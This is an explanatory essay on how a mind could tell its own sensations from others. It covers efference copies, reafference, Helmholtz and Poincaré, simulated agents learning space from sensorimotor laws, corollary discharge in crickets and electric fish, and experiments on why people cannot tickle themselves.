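# How a mind could tell itself from others by control, correlation and intention

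## The problem and the terms it needs

Anything that moves changes what it senses. When a person turns their head, the visual scene slides across the retina, and when they speak, they hear their own voice. Other changes come from outside, as when a door slams or somebody else starts talking. The *self-world distinction* is the ability to tell what one causes, or is, from everything else. The *self-other distinction* is the ability to tell oneself from other agents, which have goals and actions of their own. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and roboticists have proposed mechanisms by which a mind could make these distinctions. Nearly all of these proposals start from the same problem, that a raw sensation does not indicate where it came from.

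Suppose that two identical cursors are moving on a computer screen. One follows the user's mouse, and the other follows a program or somebody else's mouse. A stranger could watch a film of the screen for an hour without learning which cursor was the user's. If one moved more purposefully, that would only suggest that somebody was steering it, not who. The user can find out by wiggling the mouse and seeing which cursor moves with it.

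Wang, Rajananda and colleagues (2020), in *New measures of agency from an adaptive sensorimotor task*, ran something close to this experiment online. Two dots moved along separate random paths for a few seconds, and the participant's hand movements altered the path of one of them. The real cursor was invisible, so participants couldn't identify the right dot by looking for it. After each trial, they picked the dot they could control better. The program then weakened the control after a right answer and strengthened it after a wrong one, to find the level at which people choose correctly three times in four. That level averaged 1.9% in one group of 53 people and 1.5% in another of 54. The percentage is the share of the hand's movement that reached the dot, which makes the result a little less surprising than it sounds. At 1.9%, a fast sweep of 50 pixels between two frames still moves the dot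 by about one pixel, compared with a random step of 0.5 to 2.5 pixels. The researchers also excluded more than two-fifths of their recruits, mostly for failing easy trials, so the averages describe attentive participants.

These participants had their own commands to the hand and could feel the hand move, information that no film of the dots contains. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the sense of agency describes both signals as fundamentally private.

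People also know what they are trying to do, but onlookers can be bad at working it out. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a video of two pens pulling on opposite ends of a knotted rubber band over a whiteboard. One of the people holding the pens had been told only to keep the knot above a dot. None of 102 viewers at a university open day guessed this, and some thought the person was drawing a picture, such as two kangaroos boxing. Online, 26 of 203 newcomers got it right. The demonstration shows that the same movements can look like the pursuit of quite different goals. It doesn't measure how well people read each other's goals in ordinary life, and the conspicuous scribble left by the pens makes the mistake more likely.

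### The loop between action and sensation

The user's brain sends a command to the hand, the hand moves the mouse, the cursor moves, the eyes register the movement, and what they register shapes the next command. This circle is the *action-sensation loop*. The program's cursor is outside the loop because the user can see it but cannot change its path.

An *efference copy* is an internal copy of a motor command, which the brain can use to predict the command's sensory effects. Given a copy of the command "hand left", the user's brain can expect one cursor to go left. The mechanism that produces this expectation is a *forward model*. A *comparator* checks predicted or intended feedback against actual feedback. Some biologists, including Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (2021), prefer the broader term "corollary discharge",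 which covers any internal pathway by which an animal tracks its own actions and their expected effects on its senses.

The physiologists von Holst and Mittelstaedt named the two kinds of sensory change. *Reafference* is sensory change caused by one's own action, such as the sight of the cursor jumping left after a push on the mouse. *Exafference* is sensory change from outside, such as the drifting of the other cursor. The user's own cursor can produce exafference too, if somebody knocks the table. Jékely and colleagues stress that the two words describe episodes, not sense organs. A jellyfish has tilt sensors around the rim of its bell, and they respond both when its own swimming tips it over and when a wave does. No animal could solve the problem by using some senses only for itself and the rest only for the world, because most senses register both kinds of change.

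*Contingency* is how reliably an event follows an action and fails to occur without it. If a cursor goes left nine times out of ten when a user pushes the mouse left, the user can't tell whether they control it until they also hold the mouse still, because the cursor might go left just as often. Keeping still is therefore as informative as moving. *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* (2021) reports some evidence that babies made more stops, as well as more large movements, when their own movements produced a stimulation. This fits the idea that infants act and then stop to see whether the event happens anyway, though they might also stop because something interesting has happened.

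The last of these terms, *reference value*, comes from control engineering and means the value toward which a feedback controller drives what it senses. For a user who wants to hold the cursor on a moving target, the sensed quantity is the distance between them, P = C − T, where C is the cursor's position and T the target's. The error is E = R − P, where R is the reference value. *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* uses these equations to model people doing such a task. There R should be zero, because the instruction is to keep the cursor on the target. A user with R set to ten pixels would keep the cursor ten pixels to one side. A *controlled variable* is a quantity that a system keeps near its reference value despite disturbances. The user can control one cursor's distance from the target in this way, but not the other's.

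### What did I cause, which body is mine, and which agent am I?

People often treat these questions as one because, in ordinary life, they can usually answer all of them from a single observation. Someone who reaches for a cup causes the movement, uses their own arm, and has no doubt about which person in the room they are.

In *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher (2000) distinguished the *sense of agency* from the *sense of ownership*, and most later work has adopted the distinction. The sense of agency is the sense that I am the one causing or generating an action. The sense of ownership is the sense that I am the one undergoing an experience, for instance that the moving body is mine, whether or not I meant it to move. When an action is voluntary, the two coincide and Gallagher thinks nobody can tell them apart. They separate when somebody pushes me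 from behind, because I feel my own body stumble forward but did not cause the movement. The same holds when a doctor lifts my arm during an examination. The cursor is roughly the opposite case, since I cause its movement without taking it for part of my body.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Wang and colleagues define self-agency as the sense of being the "author or owner" of one's behaviour, which combines both halves of Gallagher's distinction. Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt (2026), in *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, keep the halves apart and use "ownership" mainly for the feeling that a body or a body part is one's own. It is also disputed whether this feeling exists in addition to the judgement "this is mine". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on self-consciousness describes the dilemma. If the feeling is a bare sensation, it is hard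 to see how it could convey that the hand is mine. If it does convey that, it begins to look like the judgement it was supposed to explain.

We also need to distinguish the fact of agency from the experience of it and the judgement about it. A user may move the cursor, feel that they moved it, and conclude that they moved it, and any of these can occur without the others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes errors in both directions, in which people feel that they did something they did not do, or fail to feel responsible for something they did. Choosing between two dots is a judgement, and Wang and colleagues found that people had only partial insight into how good their judgements were. On a scale where 0.5 means that confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 1 means that it perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, their participants averaged about 0.7.

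Knowing which of several agents one is poses a separate problem. *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) describes simple video games in which 124 players had to find themselves among a set of candidates before they could play effectively. People did this almost as well as an ideal player could. Looking for one's own body does not help, because no figure in such a game is the player's body in the ordinary sense. A complete description of the scene does not help either. A player could know the position and speed of every figure, and that the one in the corner is about to fall into a pit, and still have no reason to press "jump" without knowing which figure is theirs.

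The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains this gap with the story of Oedipus. Oedipus knew that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate long before he knew that he himself would, and only the later knowledge changed what he did. Defining self-conscious thoughts as those a person would express with the word "I" may be circular, because using "I" properly already requires self-consciousness. One way to avoid the circle is to look for information that could only be about oneself. The felt position of one's limbs is a good candidate, because nobody has ever felt the position of another person's elbow in that way.

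The mind still has to connect such a signal to the right thing in view, and it can get this wrong. Gallagher describes experiments on people who lack the normal feeling of where their arm is and have to rely on sight. When shown a video of somebody else's arm, such a person might say "I am moving my arm to the left."

Oka and Isoda (2026), in *Brain mechanisms underlying self-other distinction for bodily self-recognition*, suggest that the brain combines several kinds of evidence to judge whether each agent in view is "me" or "someone else". In their model, the brain keeps updating the probabilities of these two hypotheses by Bayes' rule. The evidence is whether the body looks like one's own, whether what one sees and feels matches one's own movements, and whether one sees the body from a first-person viewpoint. To test the idea, Oka and Isoda generated artificial neural activity from a hidden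 "self or other" variable, then recovered the variable from that activity. This makes the model testable, but it is not yet evidence that any brain works this way.

### The rest of the world and other agents

If a person replaces the program that drives the second cursor, the self-world distinction stays the same, because the cursor is still "not me". But the self-other distinction now applies, because whoever moves the cursor wants it to go somewhere. A mind could separate its own effects from everything else perfectly and still fail to recognize that other people have intentions.

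In *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model*, Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) follow the psychologist Jean Piaget in suggesting that the self-world distinction may have to come first. This is plausible, since it is hard to see how a creature could attribute actions to others while still confusing those actions with its own. But Manneschi and colleagues say it remains mysterious how these aspects of the self depend on one another.

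The self-other distinction may not be a single ability. Pronizius, Bukowski and Lamm (2024), in *Comparing self–other distinction across motor, cognitive and affective domains*, gave 243 people three tasks: holding back from imitating someone else's movement, taking another person's visual perspective, and keeping their own emotions out of a judgement about another's. Performance on each task had no detectable relation to performance on the others. The tasks may draw on separate processes, or the measurements may have been too noisy to show a relation. Wang and colleagues point out that behavioural tasks tend to be unreliable measures of differences between individuals.

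### Two meanings of "intentional"

In everyday English, an intentional act is one that somebody meant to do. Philosophers also use *intentionality* more broadly, for the property of being about or directed at something. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) offers "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality traces the word to the Latin *tendere*, with the image of a mind aiming at its objects like a bow, and warns against confusing it with intention. A belief that a second player is moving the other cursor has intentionality because it is about a second player, even if no such player exists, and the person who holds it need not intend anything.

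An *intention* is a state that represents an action or a goal and guides the agent towards it. It is therefore one of many kinds of state that have intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention describes three forms of it. For example, the user may intend to tidy the desktop tomorrow, move the cursor with the intention of opening a file, or simply move the cursor intentionally.

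Intentions and intentionality both matter for telling oneself from others. Intentions matter because a match between what I meant to happen and what happened is a natural clue that I made it happen, and because other agents also have intentions, which is much of what distinguishes them from inanimate things like the weather. Intentionality matters because the mechanisms seem to need states that are about something and can be wrong. For example, a prediction that the cursor will go left is about an event that may never occur, and Oedipus's discovery was a change in what he believed about himself.

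### Function and experience

A mechanism can separate self-caused from other sensations without self-awareness. A newborn turns towards a touch on the cheek, but not when the touch comes from its own hand. Manneschi and colleagues take this as a sign that babies are born with some distinction between self and world, one that involves no concept of a self and no reflection. Jékely and colleagues use the term "body-self" for any animal whose form, movements and senses are tied together so that it acts as a unit, even if it has no conscious experience or brain. Sponges have no nervous system, yet sensory cilia inside them monitor the current of water that the sponge itself pumps and can signal when the flow stops.

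Some theorists see a closer link with consciousness. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (2021) starts from a worm whose crawling stimulates its own skin without triggering its recoil reflex. On this account, efference copies evolved to separate "what is happening to me" from "what is happening out there", and conscious sensation has its roots in the same mechanism. The worm's behaviour is good evidence that its nervous system discounts touch caused by its own movement, but concluding that the worm feels anything requires a further premise. The article itself describes it as puzzling that sensation should go with consciousness.

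## Sorting sensations by what one's own commands can change

A mind that knows nothing about its body or surroundings can still notice that some of its sensations change when it tries to move and others do not. Several thinkers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries tried to base the distinction between self and world on this observation.

In *The Facts of Perception* (1878), the German physicist and physiologist Helmholtz began with the impulse to move, which we feel ourselves giving even though we don't feel the nerves that carry it. When we shift our gaze or cross a room, this impulse changes what we see, hear and touch, but not our memories, intentions, wishes or moods. Helmholtz called the relations we can directly change by will in this way "spatial", and he identified the external world with what we perceive as spatial. He assigned everything else to the inner world of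 self-consciousness.

Helmholtz was asking a different question from the one in the example of the two cursors, so the two can seem to give opposite answers. A user who wiggles a mouse wants to know what caused a movement, and the cursor that obeys the user's commands is the user's own. Helmholtz wanted to know what a sensation is a sensation of, and for him the sensations that obey my commands are the ones that tell me about things outside me. I can make a tree disappear from view by turning my head, which is a good sign that the tree is not part of my mind, whereas a bad mood stays with me wherever I look.

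Helmholtz also sorted changes by their causes. He imagined an observer without any experience, surrounded by objects at rest. The sensations stay the same until the observer gives an impulse to move. An eye movement changes them, and the opposite movement brings the earlier ones back, so the observer gradually learns which sensations can be called up at will. At another time, the same movements produce different sensations. The observer's will did not cause that difference and cannot undo it. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Fichte, Helmholtz wrote that the "Non-Ego" here forces the "Ego" to recognise it as distinct.

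Helmholtz regarded every such movement as an experiment, more convincing than passive watching because we know where the chain of causes starts. He attached two conditions. First, whatever makes us decide to move must not also change the scene. If a gust of wind makes me clutch my hat and also shakes the trees, I would be wrong to conclude that clutching my hat shakes trees. Second, the decision must not produce the new perception by a purely mental route, as in dreams, where people push a boat off from the shore and watch the surroundings slide past. Helmholtz admitted that he could not refute someone who believed that all of life is like this, and could only call the belief improbable.

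Sigmund Freud proposed a similar test in 1915. An organism that is not yet oriented in the world discovers that it can escape some stimuli, such as the heat of the sun, by using its muscles, above all by fleeing, and it ascribes these to an external world. Other stimuli, such as hunger, keep up a constant pressure whatever it does, and these are signs of an internal world of instinctual needs. The test goes wrong when an animal cannot escape an external stimulus, so the heat of a closed room should seem as internal as hunger to an animal shut inside it.

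The mathematician Henri Poincaré had already found a finer test. He too first separated changes that come with voluntary movement and muscular sensations from changes that come without them. He then noticed that we can undo some of the outside changes by moving. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2016) gives the example of a red ball that moves a metre away. Its image on the retina changes, but I can restore the old image by walking a metre after it. If the ball turns blue instead, walking won't make it red again. Poincaré called the first kind of event a displacement and the second a change of state. On his account, a ball and a chair make "the same" displacement only in the sense that the same movement of my body would correct for both. A creature that couldn't move would have no reason to distinguish displacements from other changes.

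### The sensorimotor law

A century later, in *Is There Something Out There?* (2003), Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal turned these ideas into a procedure that a computer can carry out. They suggested that brains may arrive at notions such as body, environment and space because these help them account for the link between their outputs and inputs with only a few parameters. The three, joined by Coenen, then set out the full mathematics in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors* and tried it on a richer simulation.

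Their description uses four quantities. M stands for the motor outputs, P for the configuration of the body, E for the configuration of the environment and S for the sensory inputs. Two functions connect them:

P = φa(M)

S = φb(P, E)

In the first equation, the motor outputs determine how the body is arranged. In the second, the sensor readings depend on both the body and the environment. Substituting the first into the second gives S = φ(M, E), the *sensorimotor law*. The algorithm has access only to M and S, and it has no information about what any of its inputs measures.

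The raw values of S are a poor guide to the world because they depend on how the sensors work. Philipona and colleagues therefore look for changes that leave S the same. Suppose a light sensor of unknown design moves around near a single lamp. Its readings could be on any scale, but they will be the same everywhere on a sphere centred on the lamp. Any other sensor that picks up the same information will also give a constant reading there, so this constancy is a property of the world rather than of the sensor.

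The algorithm starts from one motor output and one state of the environment. It first varies the motor output slightly while the environment stays still, and records how its inputs change. Then it holds the motor output constant while the environment moves slightly, and records the changes again. Finally, it identifies the changes that appear in both records, which either the body or the environment could have produced.

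Because the changes are small, the algorithm can treat them as directions and count how many are independent, meaning that no combination of the others would produce them. The number of shared directions is then

shared = body + environment − both together

where "both together" is the count after pooling the two records. Take a creature with one eye that can turn sideways and close its lid, in a world whose only event is a lamp circling around it. The creature can change its input in two independent ways, by shifting the image and by dimming it. The lamp can change it in one way, by shifting the image. Pooling the records still gives only two, so the shared number is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. That one is the sideways shift, which the creature can cause by turning its eye and the lamp can cause by moving.

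### The simulated rat

Philipona and colleagues applied the procedure to a virtual rat's head among nine point lights. Each of its two eyes had 40 light-sensitive cells behind a lens, with a pupil and eyelids. Two ears and eight whiskers brought the total to 90 sensor signals. Sixteen parameters controlled the head. Six set its position and orientation, and each eye had five more: three for gaze direction, one for the pupil and one for the lids.

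The researchers mixed the 90 signals at random into 300 inputs, and they derived the sixteen parameters from random mixtures of 300 motor outputs. The algorithm therefore sent out 300 numbers and got 300 back, with no indication of which related to an eye and which to a whisker.

With the lights still, the 300 outputs could change the inputs in only 14 independent ways. This is two fewer than the sixteen parameters because, for each eye, narrowing the pupil and lowering the eyelid affect the rat's sensors in the same way, by letting in less light. With the outputs constant and the lights moving, the algorithm counted 27 independent changes, three directions of movement for each of nine lights. Pooling the two sets gave 35 independent directions, six fewer than the total of 14 + 27 = 41, so the sets have six directions in common.

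Those six are the rigid movements of three-dimensional space, which are shifts along three directions and turns about three axes. Moving the head slightly to the left changes the inputs exactly as moving all nine lights slightly to the right would. When the algorithm issued the six corresponding commands, the head moved as a unit, whereas random commands had also made its eyes roll and its lids open and close. The six movements were still arbitrary mixtures of shifting and turning. To separate the two, the algorithm would have to compare the results of making two movements in one order and in the other, which Philipona and colleagues were still working on.

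The leftover numbers also make sense. Taking six from 14 leaves eight changes that only the body can make, which match the three directions of gaze and one level of light for each eye. Taking six from 27 leaves 21 changes that only the environment can make, in which the lights move relative to one another.

These leftover changes are the easy ones to attribute to the rat or the world. The rat must be the cause if one eye goes dim, because the lights in this world never dim, but it can't have made one light drift away from the other eight. The rat learns about space from the six shared changes, but it can't tell what caused them from its senses alone, so it has to take its own commands into account. If it sent no new command, the lights must have moved. If it moved its head while the lights were moving, it needs a prediction to work out how much of the change came from its own movement.

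### What the procedure takes for granted

The researchers froze the lights for one half of the experiment and the rat's commands for the other half. A real animal can keep still, but it can't stop the world from changing. Helmholtz's inexperienced observer suggests a way to check: wait until nothing changes, move, move back, and see whether the old sensations return. This would work well in a quiet room, but it would fail if something moved only when the animal did, such as another animal copying it. Part of the later theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that only the agent's own actions change what it senses. In *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, Pak (2023) describes one such version, which represents sensations as a vector and each action as a matrix that multiplies it, and lists a changing environment as an open area of research.

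The sensors must also be informative enough that, while the rat keeps still, every small change in the environment alters the inputs, and different changes alter them differently. A creature with a single light-sensitive cell would fail this condition because it couldn't tell a lamp that came closer from one that grew brighter. The rat's head also responded instantly to every command, unlike a real head.

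Experiments on kittens fit the idea that real animals learn about space by moving through a varied environment. In a study by Held and Hein, only one group of kittens received visual input that depended on their own movements. According to Pak, passive movement was not enough for the others to learn to recognise the edge of a visual cliff. Terekhov and O'Regan cite a study by Blakemore and Cooper in which kittens raised among vertical stripes were blind to the displacement of horizontal objects. Neither study shows that a kitten's brain does anything like the rat's arithmetic.

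The procedure also defines "body" oddly, since P is whatever the motor outputs control. A cursor that followed every command would belong to P, and a paralysed leg would belong to E. In Gallagher's terms, the procedure captures something close to agency but misses ownership.

### Compensable changes

Later researchers returned to Poincaré's point that an agent can learn by actively undoing changes. They call a sensory change *compensable* if the environment can cause it and the agent can cancel it by moving. In the notation above, the environment changes from E₀ to E₁, and the agent looks for a new motor output M₁ that restores the old sensation:

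φ(M₁, E₁) = φ(M₀, E₀)

Terekhov and O'Regan simulated an agent whose small retina slides inside its body. The agent scans a scene, jumps to another place and scans again. It then matches each retina position from the first scan with the position in the second scan that gives the same light readings. The list of matches describes the jump using only information the agent has, the felt positions of its retina before and after. The same list worked when the agent looked at a circle, a square, a triangle or a star.

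The agent could use these lists to recognise when something other than a displacement had happened. In one test, it jumped while a ring of lights stretched or shrank by up to half its width. In the raw inputs, a plain shift could look like a distortion, and a distortion like a slight shift. The agent could still tell them apart because only a shift matched one of its learned lists. Terekhov and O'Regan correctly describe this as distinguishing the agent's own movements from deformations of the environment. If the whole ring had moved sideways without changing shape, however, the agent would have found the same list as for its own jump, because the lists record only relative movement.

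They also describe an agent that cannot move through space and lives in a world of musical notes. It has one hair cell, like those that detect sound in the ear, and can tune it to different pitches by adjusting its stiffness. When a chord moves up by some interval, the agent can retune the cell to recover its earlier reading. It would therefore develop a "space" of pitches in which chords move around as objects do in ours. An agent learns in this way which changes it can compensate for, and these need not involve physical space.

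Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering space*, obtained a similar result with a simulated arm carrying a simple eye. Whenever an object made of ten lights moved, the program searched for arm postures that would restore the eye's earlier readings, and from these it built a map of the eye's positions. Once the program had evened out the distances, the map matched the real layout almost perfectly, apart from its scale and orientation. The researchers used some analytical shortcuts instead of full exploration, so the simulation mainly shows that the necessary information is available.

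The map left out one of the arm's abilities, rotating the eye. The researchers had never let the object rotate, so the program had no outside rotation to compensate for and treated its own rotations as changes of state. An agent could also make the opposite mistake. If it could adjust the sensitivity of its eye, it could compensate for a general dimming of the lights, and brightness would become an extra dimension of its "space". Which changes such an agent counts as spatial therefore depends partly on what its surroundings do while it is learning.

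Compensation is harder in a scene with several objects. If one of them moves and the agent follows it, the image of that object returns to where it was, but the images of the others shift, so no single movement restores the whole input. Laflaquière and colleagues suggest looking for compensation in one part of the sensory input at a time, or relying on long periods when only the agent moves.

This matters for the self-other distinction because other agents usually move while the rest of the scene stays still. But the procedure does not distinguish agents from other moving things. It would count 27 environmental parameters whether the rat's nine lights were fireflies flying where they wanted or lanterns swinging in the wind.

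## Predicting the effects of one's own movements and comparing

The simulated rat needed a prediction to tell its own head movements from those of the lights. The idea that real animals predict the sensory effects of their commands, and subtract the prediction from what they sense, goes back to *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (von Holst and Mittelstaedt, 1950). At the time, most physiologists studied reflexes, which start with a stimulus and end with a movement. In the passage that Hoffmann (2018) translates, von Holst and Mittelstaedt instead start from the outgoing command and ask what the nervous system does with the sensations the command causes.

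Fish and other animals can hold unusual postures without any reflex pulling them back. This raised a puzzle about voluntary movement because, as Powers (2022) explains in *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*, physiologists thought that postural reflexes corrected every departure from an animal's normal posture.

Flies pose the same puzzle. If a striped drum turns around a fly, the fly turns with it. When the fly turns of its own accord inside a stationary drum, the stripes also sweep across its eyes, so the same reflex ought to turn it back. A fly that couldn't tell these cases apart would be unable to turn of its own accord. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt ruled out the possibility that the fly stops seeing while it turns. They twisted a fly's head through 180 degrees, which reversed the direction in which the stripes crossed its eyes. A fly that was blind during its turns would have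 turned as usual, but this one kept turning without end.

Their explanation, the *reafference principle*, is that the fly expects a certain visual motion when it turns and subtracts it from what it sees. With its head twisted, the motion it sees is reversed, so the subtraction doubles the motion instead of cancelling it, and the reflex turns the fly further. But a year later, Mittelstaedt pointed out that the fly may not need a copy of its command. If the reflex is an ordinary feedback loop, reversing its input makes it amplify every small turn, so the fly will spin even without a copy.

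The American neurobiologist Roger Sperry independently proposed such a cancellation in 1950, the year of von Holst and Mittelstaedt's paper, to explain why fish swam in circles after he had turned an eye upside down. He called the internal signal a "corollary discharge". *Sense of agency for movements* (Christensen and Grünbaum, 2018) cites a later distinction between this signal and von Holst's efference copy. An efference copy has to cancel the reafference exactly, whereas a corollary discharge may adjust the sensory centres more loosely.

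### From a command to an error

Most psychologists use a version of this idea from Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert, who combined it with work on how the brain controls movement. *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) uses the example of picking up a cup. The brain derives a desired state, such as a hand around the handle, from the person's goal. An *inverse model* works out a motor command that should produce this state. The command goes to the muscles, and the efference copy goes to the forward model, which predicts how the hand will move and what the person will see and feel.

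The brain can use the prediction twice. Before the hand has moved, it can compare the prediction with the desired state and correct a command that would miss the cup. After the movement, it compares the prediction with the actual feedback. This later comparison is the one that could separate self-caused from other sensations:

e = s − f(x, u)

Here s is the sensed change, u is the command, x is the current state of the body, and f is the forward model, which turns the state and the command into a predicted change. The error e is the part of s that the prediction does not explain. The state x matters because the same command can have different effects in different states. For example, eyes that already point far to the right cannot turn much further right.

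Eye movements make a simple example. When the eyes turn 10° to the right, the image of the room slides 10° to the left, yet the room seems to stay still. Counting shifts to the right as positive, the equation gives these results:

| What happens | s | f(x, u) | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eyes turn 10° right in a still room | −10° | −10° | 0° |
| The eyes stay still and the scene moves 4° right | +4° | 0° | +4° |
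| The eyes turn 10° right and the scene moves 4° right | −6° | −10° | +4° |
| A finger on the eyelid pushes the eye 10° right | −10° | 0° | −10° |
| A person with paralysed eye muscles tries to look 10° right | 0° | −10° | +10° |

The error is +4° whether or not the eyes moved, so the subtraction recovers how the scene moved. The last two rows fit what people see. Pressing gently on the side of an eye makes the room seem to jump, because the image moves without any command to the eye muscles. People whose eye muscles are paralysed see the room jump in the direction they try to look, although the image on the retina has not moved.

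To recognise an effect as its own, a mind must register that it predicted a change and that the change happened. An error of zero is not enough, because someone who sits still in a quiet room also has an error of zero when they predict no change and none happens.

The subtraction also requires great accuracy. If the forward model predicts a shift of 9° when the eyes turn 10°, the room should appear to slip by 1° with each such glance. The physicist Donald MacKay raised this objection in the 1960s. In one of his examples, described by Christensen and Grünbaum, we run a finger over a smooth table. Perfect cancellation would leave us feeling nothing, but we feel a stationary table. MacKay and Mittelstaedt later argued together that the brain evaluates the sensations from its own movements instead of eliminating them, and treats them as evidence that the world is stable. A mind could distinguish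 itself from the world in either way, since both need some expectation about what a movement will do.

### Crickets and electric fish

In a few animals, biologists have traced such signals to particular cells. A male cricket sings by rubbing its wings together. The song is loud enough to dull the cricket's own hearing, yet it needs to hear other sounds between chirps. In 2006, James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig identified a neuron that runs from the cricket's singing circuits to its hearing circuits. It fires in time with the chirps and inhibits the neurons that respond to sound. This inhibition also occurs when a cricket with a missing wing makes the singing movements silently, so it must come from the song command and not from the sound.

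In crickets, a neuron carries a corollary discharge that turns down the animal's hearing during each chirp. The neuron doesn't compare expected sound with actual sound, so the call of a rival singing at the same time is muffled too.

Certain African electric fish do something closer to the equation. They send out weak electric pulses to sense nearby objects, but these pulses also disturb the receptors that detect the faint fields of other animals. In experiments published in 1981, Curtis Bell paralysed such fish so that the brain still issued the command for a pulse but no pulse followed. Bell then delivered an artificial stimulus with each command. When Bell switched the stimulus off after some minutes, the command alone now had the opposite effect on the sensory cells, inhibiting those that the stimulus had excited.

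This "negative image" corresponds to −f in the equation. Adding it to the incoming signal removes whatever usually follows the command and leaves the rest. The fish learned it within minutes for a stimulus that no fish meets in nature, so the right prediction does not have to be innate.

People seem to revise their predictions too. After losing a limb, many feel that they can still move it, and Blakemore and colleagues suggest this is because we usually experience a limb's predicted position. The brain still issues commands and the forward model still predicts movement, but no limb moves. The predictions keep failing, and the forward model eventually learns that these commands have no effect, which would explain why many patients come to feel that their phantom limb is paralysed. A mirror that shows the intact hand where the missing one would be can bring back the feeling of movement, perhaps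 because the feedback matches the commands again.

### Why people cannot tickle themselves

If the brain subtracts predicted sensations, self-produced touch should feel weaker than the same touch from outside. *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999) tested this with two robots. Participants moved one robot's arm with their left hand, and the second robot's arm copied the movement and stroked their right palm with foam. In a comparison condition, the second robot stroked the palm by itself. Participants consistently rated the self-produced strokes as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant.

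The researchers also used the robots to create a mismatch between the predicted and actual sensation while the participant still caused every stroke. They delayed the stroke by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds after the hand movement, or rotated its direction by 30, 60 or 90 degrees. The longer the delay or the larger the rotation, the more the stroke tickled. According to *Why can't you tickle yourself?* (2000), a larger discrepancy between prediction and feedback attenuates the sensation less, so it tickles more.

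Blakemore and colleagues report that none of the participants noticed the delays. Their nervous systems evidently registered an error of about a tenth of a second, since it changed how the touch felt, but the error did not lead them to think someone else was moving the foam.

Movement also dulls touch regardless of its source. *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* distinguishes this effect, *gating*, which weakens any touch on a moving limb, from *attenuation*, which weakens only self-produced touch, even on a limb at rest. In the robot experiment the touched hand was at rest, so gating cannot explain the result. Like the electric fish, people can learn a new prediction. The same article reports that people who repeatedly received a delayed touch came to find it less ticklish, and the undelayed touch more ticklish.

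*Attenuation of self-generated tactile sensations is predictive, not postdictive* reports evidence that the brain prepares to weaken the sensation of a self-produced touch before it can know the movement's outcome, rather than after judging that it produced the touch. When one finger moved to tap another but unexpectedly failed to make contact, the attenuation still occurred.

Brain scans fit this picture, though they can't show by themselves that a subtraction takes place. The London group that did the tickling studies reports in Scientific American that areas that process touch and pleasantness are less active when people tickle themselves, and that the cerebellum supplies the prediction. It is less clear where the efference copy originates. Christensen and Grünbaum describe a study in which a magnetic pulse over the primary motor cortex made people's muscles move, producing a ticklish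 touch. The touch tickled as much as usual, although the person's own motor cortex had sent the command. The copy may therefore arise earlier, while the brain is preparing the movement.

Attenuation does not appear in every experiment. Arikan and Fiehler reported at a 2025 conference that people perceived self-generated touches as stronger (*Perception of self-generated tactile stimuli is enhanced independent of spatial alignment*).

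### Is the motor command needed?

The brain might weaken its response to everything it expects, whether or not the expectation comes from a motor command. *Sensory Attenuation in the Auditory Modality as a Window Into Predictive Processing* (Kiepe, Kraus and Hesselmann, 2021) examines this possibility for sound. In the usual experiment, people press a key to play a tone and judge it quieter than the same tone played by a computer. But people who press the key also know exactly when the tone will come and what it will sound like. According to a theory based on efference copies, attenuation requires a movement. According to the rival theory, *predictive processing*, the brain attenuates any expected sound, and one's own actions are merely an especially good guide to what to expect.

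The evidence is mixed. In one experiment that Kiepe and colleagues describe, a highly predictable tone produced a smaller N1, an electrical brain response about a tenth of a second after a sound, even though the listeners had done nothing to cause the tone. When they pressed a button on cue to produce it, the N1 became larger. Knowing the pitch in advance also increases attenuation, and listeners can learn the pitch from earlier tones as well as from their own key presses. Another experiment separated the effects of predicting a tone's timing and controlling it. Both contributed, but together they did not account for the whole effect, so starting a sound oneself seems to matter beyond its timing.

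How loud a self-produced tone seems can also depend on attention and on the tone's actual volume. In one study, people heard their own tones as quieter only when they were attending to something else, such as the feel of the button. In another, loud self-produced tones seemed quieter than usual, but barely audible ones seemed louder, an increase that subtracting a prediction should never produce.

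The results for touch are harder to explain by general expectation. A touch on one hand feels weaker the closer the other hand gets, but only when the movement gives reason to expect self-touch. The robot's delays likewise changed only the relation between the movement and the stroke.

Even where attenuation depends on the motor command, a mind cannot tell from attenuation which sensations it caused. Kiepe and colleagues point out that a person can hardly distinguish a weakened self-produced sound from an outside sound that really is quieter. To identify the sensations it caused, the brain would have to use the match between prediction and feedback directly, not only to weaken the sensation.

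### Does a match produce the sense of agency?

Many psychologists think that the brain does use the match in this way, and that this produces the sense of agency. On this *comparator model*, I feel that I made a movement when the predicted and actual feedback agree, but not when they differ. Frith and others developed the model partly to explain why some people with schizophrenia believe that somebody else controls their movements. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) treat corollary discharge as a way to mark the boundary between self and world, but say only that it may contribute to the sense of agency.

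In *The case for the comparator model*, the philosopher Glenn Carruthers (2010) described what would refute the model. It would be refuted if someone felt a sense of agency even though their brain did not represent the actual feedback, made no prediction, or did both but did not compare them. It would also be refuted if the comparison worked normally but the person felt no agency.

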